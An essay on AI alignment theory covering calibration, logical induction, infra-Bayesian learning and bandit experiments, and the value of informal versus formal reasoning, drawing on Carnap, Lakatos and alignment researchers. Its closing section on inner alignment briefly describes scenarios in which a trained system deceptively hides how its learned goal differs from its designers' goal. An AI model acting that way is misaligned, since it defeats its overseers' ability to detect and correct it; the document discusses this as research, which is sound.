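Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, a forecast of 50 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated, though anyone who noticed the pattern could do much better. Later work extended the guarantee to chosen groups of days, such as all days that follow a dry one. The constant forecast is not calibrated on that group, because those days are always wet. Each group must still contain enough days for the errors to average out.

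*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, gives a related guarantee for beliefs about mathematics. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, and each day the inductor sets a price for every share. Traders are programs that run in a reasonable (polynomial) time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The inductor is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices.

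"Logical Induction" constructs a program that does this. The program simulates more and more traders and sets prices at which their combined orders cannot make money. Such prices exist because every trader's order must vary smoothly with the price. Take a statement that amounts to "today's price for this share is below 50 cents". A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at any price. A trader whose order varies smoothly cannot do this, and the inductor's prices for such statements approach 50 cents.

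The prices converge as proofs accumulate, unlike those of the learner that updates a computable prior on each new proof. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in some remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. None of this requires a true hypothesis. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, so the prices can be bad for any finite length of time, and the program is far too slow to use. The guarantee also covers beliefs and not actions, because a share in "the fish would have been better" never pays out if the diner never orders the fish.

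### Hypotheses that leave things out

These guarantees keep complete hypotheses but weaken the standard of comparison. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, allows incomplete hypotheses.

A hypothesis in this theory can be a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. For example, the distributions that give heads a probability from 40 to 60 per cent form a credal set. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism and are also used outside it. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses a credal set to represent changes in the source of a learner's data, and derives limits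 on the learner's errors both with and without realizability.

An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable member of the set, then takes the policy for which this is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in h}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

Suppose 100 bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the learner may bet 1 point at even odds on 0 or on 1, or not bet. It hypothesises that every even-numbered bit is 0 and assumes nothing about the odd-numbered bits. It therefore bets on 0 at every even position. At odd positions, either bet loses 1 point in the worst case, so it does not bet. If its hypothesis is true, it finishes with 50 points whatever the odd bits are.

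A Bayesian learner needs probabilities for the odd bits too. Suppose it predicts the even bits correctly and treats the odd ones as flips of a coin with an unknown fixed bias. If an opponent generates the odd bits by the construction of $x$, they alternate, and the learner loses a point on every second one, finishing with 25 points. But if every odd bit is 1, it soon learns to predict 1 and finishes with 99, while the infra-Bayesian learner still has 50.

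The infra-Bayesian learner can do better with a second hypothesis, that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are 1. It can then bet on 1 at odd positions until it sees a 0 at one of them, which refutes that hypothesis and loses the learner 1 point. It finishes with at least 49 points whatever the odd bits are, and with 100 if the second hypothesis is true.

In general, the aim is to earn nearly as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy and Pathak state this for bandits. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(a)$ to every arm $a$, and in each round an adversary may choose any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for the arm that the learner picked. If $r$ is the reward and $h^*$ the true hypothesis, the guaranteed value $V_h$ and the regret $R_T$ are

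$$V_h = \max_{a}\,\min_{P \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r], \qquad\qquad R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The guarantee is that $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ for every hypothesis in the class, so the learner's average reward is at least $V_{h^*}$ minus an amount that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Regret can be negative if the world turns out better than the worst case.

An agent that learns from evidence by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can end up abandoning its own plan. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, A and B, and assigns no probabilities to them. An alarm will ring with probability 50 per cent under A and 1 per cent under B. If it doesn't ring, the agent gets 1 point. If it rings, the agent can play safe and get 0.6, or gamble and get 0.8 on average under A and nothing under B.

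| | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, judged in advance | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Play safe, judged in advance | 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.8 |
| Gamble, judged by Bayes' rule after the alarm | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Play safe, judged by Bayes' rule after the alarm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the alarm rings, the best plan is to gamble if it does. Once it has rung, playing safe is best under the same worst-case rule. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal by keeping two extra numbers with each distribution, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The first is the probability that the distribution gave to the evidence, and the second is the expected value from the events that the evidence has ruled out. For B these are 0.01 and 0.99, so gambling still scores 0.01 × 0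 + 0.99 = 0.99. For A it scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9. These are the same scores as before the alarm, so the agent keeps to its plan.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only stateless problems, where a choice doesn't affect the next situation. As a check, they gave it a single precise prior in four two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

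Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit whose reward probabilities could change at every step, between 30 and 70 per cent for arm 1 and between 40 and 80 per cent for arm 2. The agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The baselines were Bayesian agents, each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these picked arm 1. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, while an agent that always picks arm 1 can lose up to 0.5. The comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pick arm 2.

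Another experiment used *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, open box as well. The open box held 1 dollar, and the closed box held either 10 dollars or nothing. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule, not its ability to cope when the truth is outside its class.

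In the most informative experiment, one arm gave 1 point with probability 70 per cent and the other with probability 30 per cent, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70 per cent arm was a trap that also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky, and the Bayesian agents had a prior.

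| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

Aryal and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness to misspecification, but realizability held throughout. The Bayesian agent that did badly gave risky worlds a probability of 1 per cent, so its prior contained the truth but was far from correct, like the doctor who was 98 per cent sure of influenza. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of 10 points. An agent that knows which arm gives the higher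 reward should avoid the trapped arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4 per cent, since $0.7 - 10 \times 0.04 = 0.3$. A Bayesian with a prior of 5 per cent would probably have been cautious too. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that nobody had to supply that number, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret corresponds to picking the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

### How much computation it takes

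A regret guarantee is of little use if no computer can run the learner. Kosoy had earlier shown that regret can be kept to order $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of bandits with credal sets, which she and Appel call *robust bandits*, but she did not bound the computing time. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak identified a special case with a learner that runs in polynomial time.

In this setting, a hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. For example, a farmer might choose a mix of fertilisers (the arm) and harvest wheat and barley (the outcome). A hypothesis could fix how the total harvest depends on the mix but leave open how it divides between the two crops. If wheat earns 3 points a tonne and barley 2, the worst case is all barley, so a mix that yields 10 tonnes guarantees at least 20 points. The farmer can get this guarantee by learning how the mix affects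 the total, without having to predict how much of each crop will grow.

The learner keeps a region of outcomes that it has reason to think possible and scores each arm by the worst reward within that region. It then plays the arm with the highest score. The region starts too small, so the scores are generally too optimistic. If the arm earns what its score suggested, the learner loses little. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges it, and the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A first version, which repeats each arm for a fixed number of rounds, has regret of the order of $T^{2/3}$. A better version moves on as soon as the evidence against the current region is strong enough, which brings the regret down to about $\sqrt{T}$, the lowest possible order. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that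 is 1,000 points instead of 10,000. (Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, which worked from their notes.)

Kosoy and Pathak's learner needs the possible arms and the possible outcomes each to form a ball, and small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard. If the outcomes are instead proportions that add up to one, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is intractable. The same is true if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. They also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is still hard.

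### Does realizability return one level up?

A sceptic can object that infra-Bayesianism only moves the assumption from complete descriptions to partial ones. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that their class must still contain a true hypothesis. If one in a thousand of the even bits in the example is 1, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is false, and its guarantee of 50 points no longer holds.

A partial description can be true even when no complete one is available to the agent. For example, "the even bits are 0" remains true even if the odd bits come from a program that runs the agent's own code and does the opposite, as in the construction of $x$. An embedded agent can therefore have a true hypothesis without the reflective oracle that a complete hypothesis needed. The designer can also allow for exceptions. If the hypothesis is that each even bit is 0 with at least 99 per cent probability,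 betting on 0 still guarantees an average of 0.98 points.

The partial description "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees nothing, much as the veto condition was trivial when one utility function rejected every plan. The designer must therefore assume that the class contains a true hypothesis informative enough to be useful. This assumption is weaker than ordinary realizability, and the designer can often defend it by pointing to a particular regularity in the world. Observation alone may not confirm it, because even if a thousand even-numbered bits have all been 0, the next one could be 1.

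The reply doesn't extend to value learning as it stands. In robust bandits, the learner knows how much reward each outcome brings and is uncertain only about how actions lead to outcomes. A machine that doesn't know whether Ben likes tea could put both possibilities in a credal set. Under the worst-case rule, it would then toss a coin or leave him alone, which may be sensible, but it still wouldn't know what he wants.

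### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares a maximin rule with two other rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. *E-admissibility* permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, and *maximality* permits any option that no single alternative beats under every distribution. If the learner knows nothing about an odd bit, both rules permit betting on 0, betting on 1 and not betting. They avoid pessimism, but they don't determine a choice, and a learner that follows them could lose 50 points on the odd bits. Maximin appeals to Kosoy and Appel because it gives a lower limit on what the agent will earn.

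Its caution is also less extreme than the name suggests. The agent considers the worst expected value, not the worst possible outcome, and it can assign ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses even though it assigns none to the members of each hypothesis. Suppose an office worker can stay at work, which is worth 10 points if the building stands and 0 if it collapses, or go home, which is worth 2 points either way. With complete Knightian uncertainty about a collapse, the worst case of staying is 0, so the worker goes home every day. Suppose instead that the worker gives a probability of 95 per cent to the hypothesis that the building is sound, and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything might happen to it. Staying then scores 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, against 2 for going home, so the worker stays. A hypothesis under which every action is equally bad has no effect on the choice, because it lowers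 every score by the same amount.

This defence depends on assigning a probability to the danger, which the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment did not do. If it had given risky worlds a probability of 1 per cent, it could have taken the better arm in the safe worlds, but it could also have made the same mistake as the Bayesian agent when 99 per cent of worlds were risky. The designer has to decide which uncertainties should be given probabilities, without guidance from the theory.

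## Why reason informally about a problem before formalising it?

Designers have to decide in ordinary words which uncertainties to give probabilities to, and whether a guarantee is the one people need. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the participant who wanted the machine to question a human overseer argued that informal reasoning of this kind should often come before formal work. Demski had said that the case for maximising expected utility was unclear and that "we'd want the case to be clear", though he wasn't calling it wrong. The commenter answered that "you have to start somewhere" and that discussion can help make things clear. For instance, the commenter hadn't previously thought of searching for a hypothesis under which a promising treat kills the pet alien.

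### Two meanings of calibration

The same discussion shows what informal talk can achieve. The commenter described calibration as "knowing what you know" and hoped that calibrated learning would solve most of the problems in making AI safe. In an online quiz, they had always been right when extremely confident, and right 66 per cent of the time when slightly confident. They also expected a calibrated machine to notice when it met something unfamiliar, widen its range of estimates and ask its overseer.

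Demski replied that machine-learning researchers distinguish these two properties. The quiz measured calibration in his sense, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The second property is closer to *knows-what-it-knows learning*, in which a learner makes no claim until it has enough evidence to identify the right answer.

Suppose a translation program assigns 90 per cent confidence to its translation of each of 1,000 French sentences, and 900 of the translations are correct. It then receives its first Welsh sentence, assigns 90 per cent confidence again, and produces nonsense. It has now translated 900 of 1,001 sentences correctly, so it is still almost perfectly calibrated. A knows-what-it-knows learner would have abstained instead of translating the Welsh sentence.

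The commenter's plan to question the overseer about strange proposals needs the second property. A researcher could correctly prove that a machine met the textbook definition of calibration, and the machine could still give a confident and wrong estimate for the one unfamiliar plan that mattered. The distinction wasn't new, since computer scientists had formally defined knows-what-it-knows learning in 2008, but it took an informal conversation to show that the commenter was using one word for both properties.

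### What a proof cannot check

We can expand the commenter's brief defence into an argument. People first ask a question in ordinary words, such as whether a machine will notice that a plan is unlike anything it has seen. A theorem answers a question about defined terms, so it answers the original question only if the definitions capture what people were asking. No proof from those definitions can establish that they do, because the original question has no formal statement to compare them with. Someone has to test the definitions informally, against examples and the purpose of the question.

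The earlier dispute about errors in inferred rewards followed this pattern. Skalse and Abate objected to the way Hong and colleagues measured errors, but didn't find a mistake in their proof. A reader can judge the objection from the tea and coffee example, without any mathematics.

Researchers who already have a formal model can have the same difficulty. The AI Safety Camp team had symbols for the true utility, the proxy and the error, but still had to ask what would make a machine's prior ideal. The *AISC team report* calls this topic difficult to think about and "very philosophical". The team's best guess is that the prior must include everything the designers know about where the proxy might diverge from the goal, including rules such as "don't kill people". This guess is sensible, but the team could not have confirmed it using the model.

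The argument shows that informal judgement is necessary, but not that it has to come first. A researcher could write down a definition, prove a theorem about it, and only then ask whether the definition was any good. To defend the commenter's order, we need a reason to think that checking late takes more work, or that people tend to skip the check if they leave it until later.

The argument doesn't excuse anyone from being rigorous, either. Every statistical guarantee the commenter had seen rested on an unreasonable or impractical assumption about the world, and the commenter doubted that one without such an assumption was possible. Demski agreed that guarantees are often impractical and at best describe toy models, but he had little sympathy for attempts to do without strong arguments of some kind.

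### Clarifying a concept before replacing it

Philosophers had discussed the order of these steps long before. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, the replacement of an inexact concept (the *explicandum*) with an exact one (the *explicatum*). He warned against stating the problem carelessly just because the old concept is inexact. He said the first step is to make the old concept as clear as possible with informal explanations and examples. Someone explicating "salt", for instance, should first say whether they mean table salt or the chemist's much wider class of compounds.

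Carnap then gave four criteria for a good replacement. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with a narrower biological one. The last column applies his criteria to the Bayesian definition of realizability, that a true hypothesis has a positive prior.

| Criterion | What it requires | "Fish" | Positive prior for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
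| Similarity | The new concept can stand in for the old one in most cases | Trout stay, whales go | Fits the doctor who had left out measles, but not a continuum of coin biases |
| Exactness | Explicit rules govern its use | A definition within zoology | One inequality, $w > 0$ |
| Fruitfulness | It supports many general statements | Animals in the new class share many other traits | The $\ln(1/w)$ limit on prediction losses |
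| Simplicity | It is as simple as the other three allow | Fairly simple | Very simple |

Carnap thought a large gain in fruitfulness could justify a large departure from ordinary usage. He held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory but never exactly right or wrong, because the concept it starts from is inexact. His criteria support only part of the commenter's position. We can judge similarity as soon as we have a definition and some examples, but we usually learn whether a concept is fruitful by trying to prove things with it.

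P. F. Strawson objected, in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap, that replacing a concept changes the subject. People are puzzled by the concepts they already use, and an exact substitute doesn't remove that puzzlement. He compared offering one to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. Nobody, he argued, accuses a bacteriologist who cuts thin slices of tissue with a special instrument of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife properly.

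Which of them is right about realizability depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know how many prediction errors a spam filter will make needs a useful formal concept, and it doesn't matter if "the truth is in the class" no longer means quite what it did in conversation. Someone who asks whether a machine knows what she wants is using an everyday concept, so Strawson's objection has more force. If a designer defines her values as the output of a procedure, as Armstrong proposed, she can still ask whether she values that output, and the definition doesn't settle the question.

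Georg Kreisel showed in 1967 that people can sometimes prove things about an informal concept without replacing it. He called this *informal rigour*. His example was logical validity, for sentences built from words such as "all", "some", "and" and "not". Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true however we interpret its other words. Two formal concepts lie on either side of this one. A sentence is *derivable* if a standard list of rules produces it, and *true in all models* if it holds in every structure that set theory can describe. Kreisel's argument runs in a circle:

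$$\text{derivable} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{informally valid} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{true in all models} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{derivable}$$

The first step holds because each rule plainly preserves truth under any interpretation. The second holds because the structures of set theory are among the possible interpretations. The third is a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved decades earlier. All three concepts therefore apply to exactly the same sentences, although nobody has defined the middle one.

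The same method would settle what counts as a "good enough" prior if someone found a condition that every good enough prior meets and proved that any prior meeting it is good enough. Realizability can't be that condition. The town with the flood wall would have decided correctly with a false hypothesis, so realizability isn't necessary. The machine that chose plan B had the true utility function in its class and still chose the worst plan according to that function, so realizability isn't enough either.

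### Two traps for mathematicians

The reason for reasoning informally first may be how people treat a definition once they have one. In a comment on his own post, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) says that a formal model looks far more serious, and more like research, than the vague intuition behind it. He trained in theoretical computer science, and he has described two traps that he thinks people with that background risk falling into when they attempt *deconfusion*, research meant to make an unclear concept clear enough to reason about reliably.

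One risk of formalising too early is that a researcher who is tired of muddy discussion writes down a hasty definition, becomes attached to it, and studies its properties without asking any more whether it fits the idea. adamShimi says he did this himself. He had published a formal account of *goal-directedness*, the extent to which a system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and John Wentworth (johnswentworth in the earlier exchange about self-models) pointed out the mistake. adamShimi had also written a post arguing that he needn't look at what the concept was for, and later decided that this was wrong too.

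The other trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Mathematicians admire sophisticated objects, elegance and generality, but adamShimi faults an elegant definition if it loses a crucial detail. In his experience, most useful definitions in this field need only basic tools such as graphs and probability distributions. He mentions infra-Bayesianism as a possible exception because its definitions use fairly advanced mathematics, though he isn't sure they have to.

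His remedies are mostly ways to find out early that a definition is wrong:

- Distrust any feeling of certainty about it, since a clean formula makes people overconfident.
- Imagine that it has already failed, and look for where. He tested his own account of goal-directedness by looking for cases where it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite.
- List examples that the concept should include and examples that it should exclude, and try explaining it with no mathematics at all.
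- Build several simple models that contradict one another, so that nobody can adopt one without further thought.
- Refuse to go formal for a while.

He learned the last of these from Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant said that he abstracts and generalises much as people do in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, but that they work formally throughout, while he leaves his ideas vague until they reach their final formal version.

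Wentworth advises starting from applications, working out what one use of the concept requires before looking at the next. He insists that one use isn't enough, and generally doesn't expect good results from fewer than three. He compares using several applications to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from different places.

A definition of realizability based on only one use of the concept can mislead. To predict flips of a bent coin, an agent only needs to give the coin's true bias a positive prior probability. An agent choosing between flattery and honesty needs a single hypothesis that is right about the results of both actions. An agent inferring whether Alice cares about her paper also needs a hypothesis class that includes her tendency to put things off. A researcher who had considered only the coin would have had no reason to mention actions or human biases in the definition.

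The evidence for these traps is one researcher's experience and the habits of two colleagues he admires. It makes attachment a plausible reason to delay formalising, but doesn't show how often delaying helps. adamShimi thinks his advice could harm people from philosophy and most of the social sciences, who already distrust formalisation, and he encourages them to build more mathematical models.

### A formula and its counterexamples

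Imre Lakatos gave a much more detailed case of a definition changing under criticism. His *Proofs and Refutations*, which he first published as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, is an imaginary classroom discussion whose pupils repeat arguments that mathematicians had made over the previous two centuries. Their subject is Leonhard Euler's formula for *polyhedra*, solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

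$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 is 2.

The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. We imagine that the surface is made of rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. This leaves one face fewer, so we have to show that $V - E + F = 1$ for the flat network. We draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. We then remove triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 is 1.

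A square picture frame can be made from four straight pieces of wood that meet at slanted joints. It has 16 corners, because the front and the back each have four outer and four inner ones. Each piece has a front, a back, an outer side and an inner side, which makes 16 faces. There are 32 edges: 16 around the outer and inner squares on the front and back, 8 joining front to back, and 8 along the slanted joints. The formula gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

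One pupil responds to such cases by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron to exclude them, which Lakatos calls *monster-barring*. This saves the formula, but the definition changes with each new counterexample, for no reason except to exclude it. A theorist of value learning who excluded forgetful patients, on the ground that they have no real preferences, would be doing the same thing. Another response is to restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This protects the formula from counterexamples but leaves out many dented solids for which it also holds.

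The better response is to find the step of the proof that fails. If we cut one face out of the picture frame, the rest still has a hole through it, so it can't be stretched flat without tearing or folding. The pupils can therefore make that step a condition by requiring that the surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed.

A larger cube with a small cube standing in the middle of its top face shows that this condition isn't enough. If we cut out the bottom face, the rest will lie flat, but the solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 is 3. This time the step with the diagonals fails, because the top face is now a ring around the small cube, and the first line drawn from its inner boundary to its outer one adds an edge without splitting the face. The pupils therefore need a second condition, that no face is ring-shaped. The argument depends on both properties,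 and nobody had a reason to define them before there was a proof to examine.

Lakatos only partly supports the commenter. If the pupils had fixed a definition of "polyhedron" at the start and refused to discuss it, their theorem would have been either false or needlessly narrow. But they found the right conditions by attempting a proof, not by talk alone. Similarly, deriving the $\ln(1/w)$ limit showed that the limit itself doesn't depend on realizability.

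### How many claims are in "the truth is in the class"?

We can examine the definition of realizability in the same way. Suppose a program controls the heating in Ines's flat. It has ten hypotheses about her ideal temperature, one for each whole degree from 16 to 25, and she is comfortable within one degree of her ideal. A theorist who formalises immediately might write that realizability holds if one of the ten hypotheses is true and has a positive prior. If we then ask how the program could still fail her, we can distinguish at least five claims.

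| Claim | How it might be false | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ines has an ideal temperature | Her answer depends on how someone asks | A measure of success that doesn't mention an ideal, such as few complaints |
| The class can express it | She wants 21 degrees by day and 17 at night | Hypotheses that include the time of day |
| It has enough weight to affect the decision | She wants 17, but the program mostly expects people to want 22 to 24 | Asking her before choosing |
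| The prior is correct | Far more tenants want 17 than the program assumes | Records from other flats |
| Her behaviour reveals it | She opens a window instead of touching the dial | A model of behaviour that includes windows |

The theorist's definition combines the first two claims and omits the other three. A designer who knew only that "realizability fails" would probably add hypotheses, which is the right remedy for the second problem but doesn't help with the others.

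Even with the third and fourth claims, one can be true while the other is false. Say the program assigns a probability of 15 per cent to each of 22, 23 and 24 degrees, and about 8 per cent to each of the other seven temperatures. It sets the heating to 23, which by its figures has a 45 per cent chance of suiting Ines. If those figures match the tenants' actual wishes, the prior is correct and no other fixed setting would please more of them, but Ines, who wants 17, is still much too hot.

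Demski's post goes through a similar series of questions in prose. He asks what would make a prior good enough, then whether putting enough weight on the true utility function would suffice, and then whether there is a true utility function at all. If there is one but the class of candidates can't represent it, he sees no clear guarantee, though overlap between the candidates and the truth might help. If there isn't one, he isn't sure how even to ask how well the machine is doing. A paper that opened with "let $U^*$ be the true utility function" would have assumed, without discussion, that one exists.

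### From philosophy to mathematics, and back

While directing MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser described a sequence for AI safety research that begins with philosophy, turns it into mathematics, and then turns the mathematics into engineering. His main example was the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Philosophers had argued for centuries about what it means for one thing to cause another. Pearl represented causes as arrows in a diagram and distinguished seeing a value from setting it. In his notation, $P(\text{sun} \mid \text{needle at fair})$ is the chance of sunshine when a barometer reads "fair", and $P(\text{sun} \mid do(\text{needle at fair}))$ is the chance after someone has pushed the needle there. The first is high, but the second is the usual chance of sunshine, because pushing the needle doesn't change the weather.

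adamShimi objects that most researchers no longer expect to formalise all of philosophy and then build the result, partly because it may be impossible and partly because there may not be time. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that Muehlhauser had never proposed that. He had claimed only that research starts with fuzzy ideas and puzzles and tries to move in a more formal direction, and Pearl's work was valuable because it made people less confused about causes. adamShimi conceded that he had exaggerated, but maintained that most of the field's big insights and arguments came from less formal thinking. He also pointed out that Garrabrant's later work on *finite factored sets* questions some of Pearl's assumptions, so mathematics that has already succeeded may send researchers back to the philosophy.

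Bensinger describes MIRI's own research as indirect too. He says the researchers tried to sketch how to build a safe machine, immediately ran into problems with self-reference and with reasoning about actions not taken, and tried to resolve those so that they could return to the sketch. *Embedded Agency* collects problems of this kind, and an informal survey suited them because nobody yet knew which definitions to use for many of them.

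Whether such research must end in an exact theory depends on its purpose. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) examine the case for this line of MIRI's work and find that its supporters had been making several different arguments that sound alike. One is that becoming less confused about agents would help people avoid, notice and fix dangerous flaws, which requires no precise theory and perhaps no final theory at all. A more ambitious argument requires a theory exact enough to build a safe agent from the ground up. A third requires a theory that predicts how any agent will behave, including one built by someone else using methods nobody understands.

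They call a theory precise if people can build further layers of theory on top of it, as economists tried to derive inflation and recessions from the choices of individual buyers. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy that is useful in one place. The commenter's image of the prior as a net is imprecise. A designer can use it as a reminder to check whether the prior has missed the truth, but nobody could calculate from it how many examples a learner needs.

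Years of informal discussion had left these arguments confused with one another, which counts against relying on discussion alone. Rice and Manheim separated them mostly in prose, with a little logic. If $P(x)$ means that we can understand and predict agent $x$ in a satisfying way, the second argument needs a theory that makes $\exists x\,P(x)$ true (there is at least one such agent), while the third needs one that makes $\forall x\,P(x)$ true (every agent is like this).

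### Rough sketches in symbols

"In a satisfying way" has no exact definition, so those two formulas are no more a finished theory than the sentences around them. They suggest that informal reasoning can include mathematics. A commenter made this point in reply to Chris Leong, who writes about AI alignment and was worried about research on idealised agents. The commenter said that such research looks formal but doesn't take place in an established setting with agreed rules. People in physics and economics often use mathematics to outline a problem as roughly as others do in words.

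Leong didn't deny this. He worried that someone who stumbles on a mathematical model will easily start looking for confirmation of it and stop asking whether it makes sense from first principles. This is adamShimi's trap of attachment, and even someone who is only doodling can fall into it. People can also fall into it with ordinary English. They can repeat "One of your hypotheses represents the true state of affairs" for years without noticing how many claims it combines. By contrast, the example of the fair coin and its two false hypotheses uses exact numbers, but nobody is likely to mistake it for a theory of value learning.

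A sketch in symbols can also improve an informal proposal. In the 2019 discussion, the commenter who had admitted to being fuzzy about realizability suggested that a machine should distrust high scores for unfamiliar plans. It should start by assuming that any such plan is as good as the average unfamiliar plan, and need a fair amount of evidence to believe otherwise. We can write this as

$$\text{estimate} = m + \lambda\,(s - m),$$

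where $s$ is the plan's score, $m$ is the average value of unfamiliar plans, and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the machine trusts the score. Suppose $m$ is 0.2, a strange plan scores 0.95, and the best familiar plan is reliably worth 0.7. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the strange plan's estimate is 0.275 and the machine chooses the familiar one. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the estimate is 0.875 and it chooses the strange one. The choice changes when $\lambda$ passes two-thirds.

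The formula proves nothing about safety and may be the wrong way to express the idea, but it shows that the proposal depends on two numbers and that someone has to supply the average value of untried plans.

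## What does a formal statement catch that informal reasoning misses?

Writing a working program forces people to settle details of an idea that they could leave undecided through years of discussion without noticing. A commenter made this point to adamShimi, who had warned against formalising too early. Researchers who think they have understood a concept but cannot formalise it may still be confused, the commenter argued. The commenter borrowed a test from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky: whether you understand a property well enough to write a program that has it, even if the program may be useless for anything else. Productive research will therefore leave behind many formal definitions that look premature or pointless, because people wrote them to check their own understanding.

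We can apply this test to a proposal from the 2019 discussion that a machine should ask its overseer whenever plausible utility functions disagree. A programmer would have to decide which functions are plausible, how much disagreement triggers a question, and what the machine does while it waits for an answer. The people in the discussion could leave all three undecided.

adamShimi agreed with almost all of the argument. He accepted that anyone who has completely clarified a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model or a program. But he thought partly clarified concepts were valuable too, and pointed out that researchers already use many of them, such as deception, without a full definition. How much precision they need depends on the application. This is reasonable, but people who stop halfway may not know which part is missing.

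### Misconceptions about inner alignment

*Inner alignment* is the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its designers trained it on. Training selects a program that scores well, but that program may be pursuing a different goal that leads to the same behaviour during training. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

Most early work on this problem was informal or semi-formal. Demski complained in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that this informality had led to misconceptions. Researchers had used analogies with evolution, and stories about how a system might become deceptive, to show that the problem was plausible. Demski found that some people mistook these illustrations for the problem itself, and thought that if a story didn't apply to their system, the system was safe.

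Demski gives examples from conversations. One researcher wanted to prevent a scenario in which a system acquires a roughly correct goal early in training and later learns to hide how it differs from the designers' goal. The plan was to give the early goal some broadly good features, such as a dislike of risk. Demski answered that nobody had a formal connection between the training goal and the learned one, so nobody could guarantee even those features. A second person concluded from the analogy with evolution that programs trained only to predict text would not have the problem.

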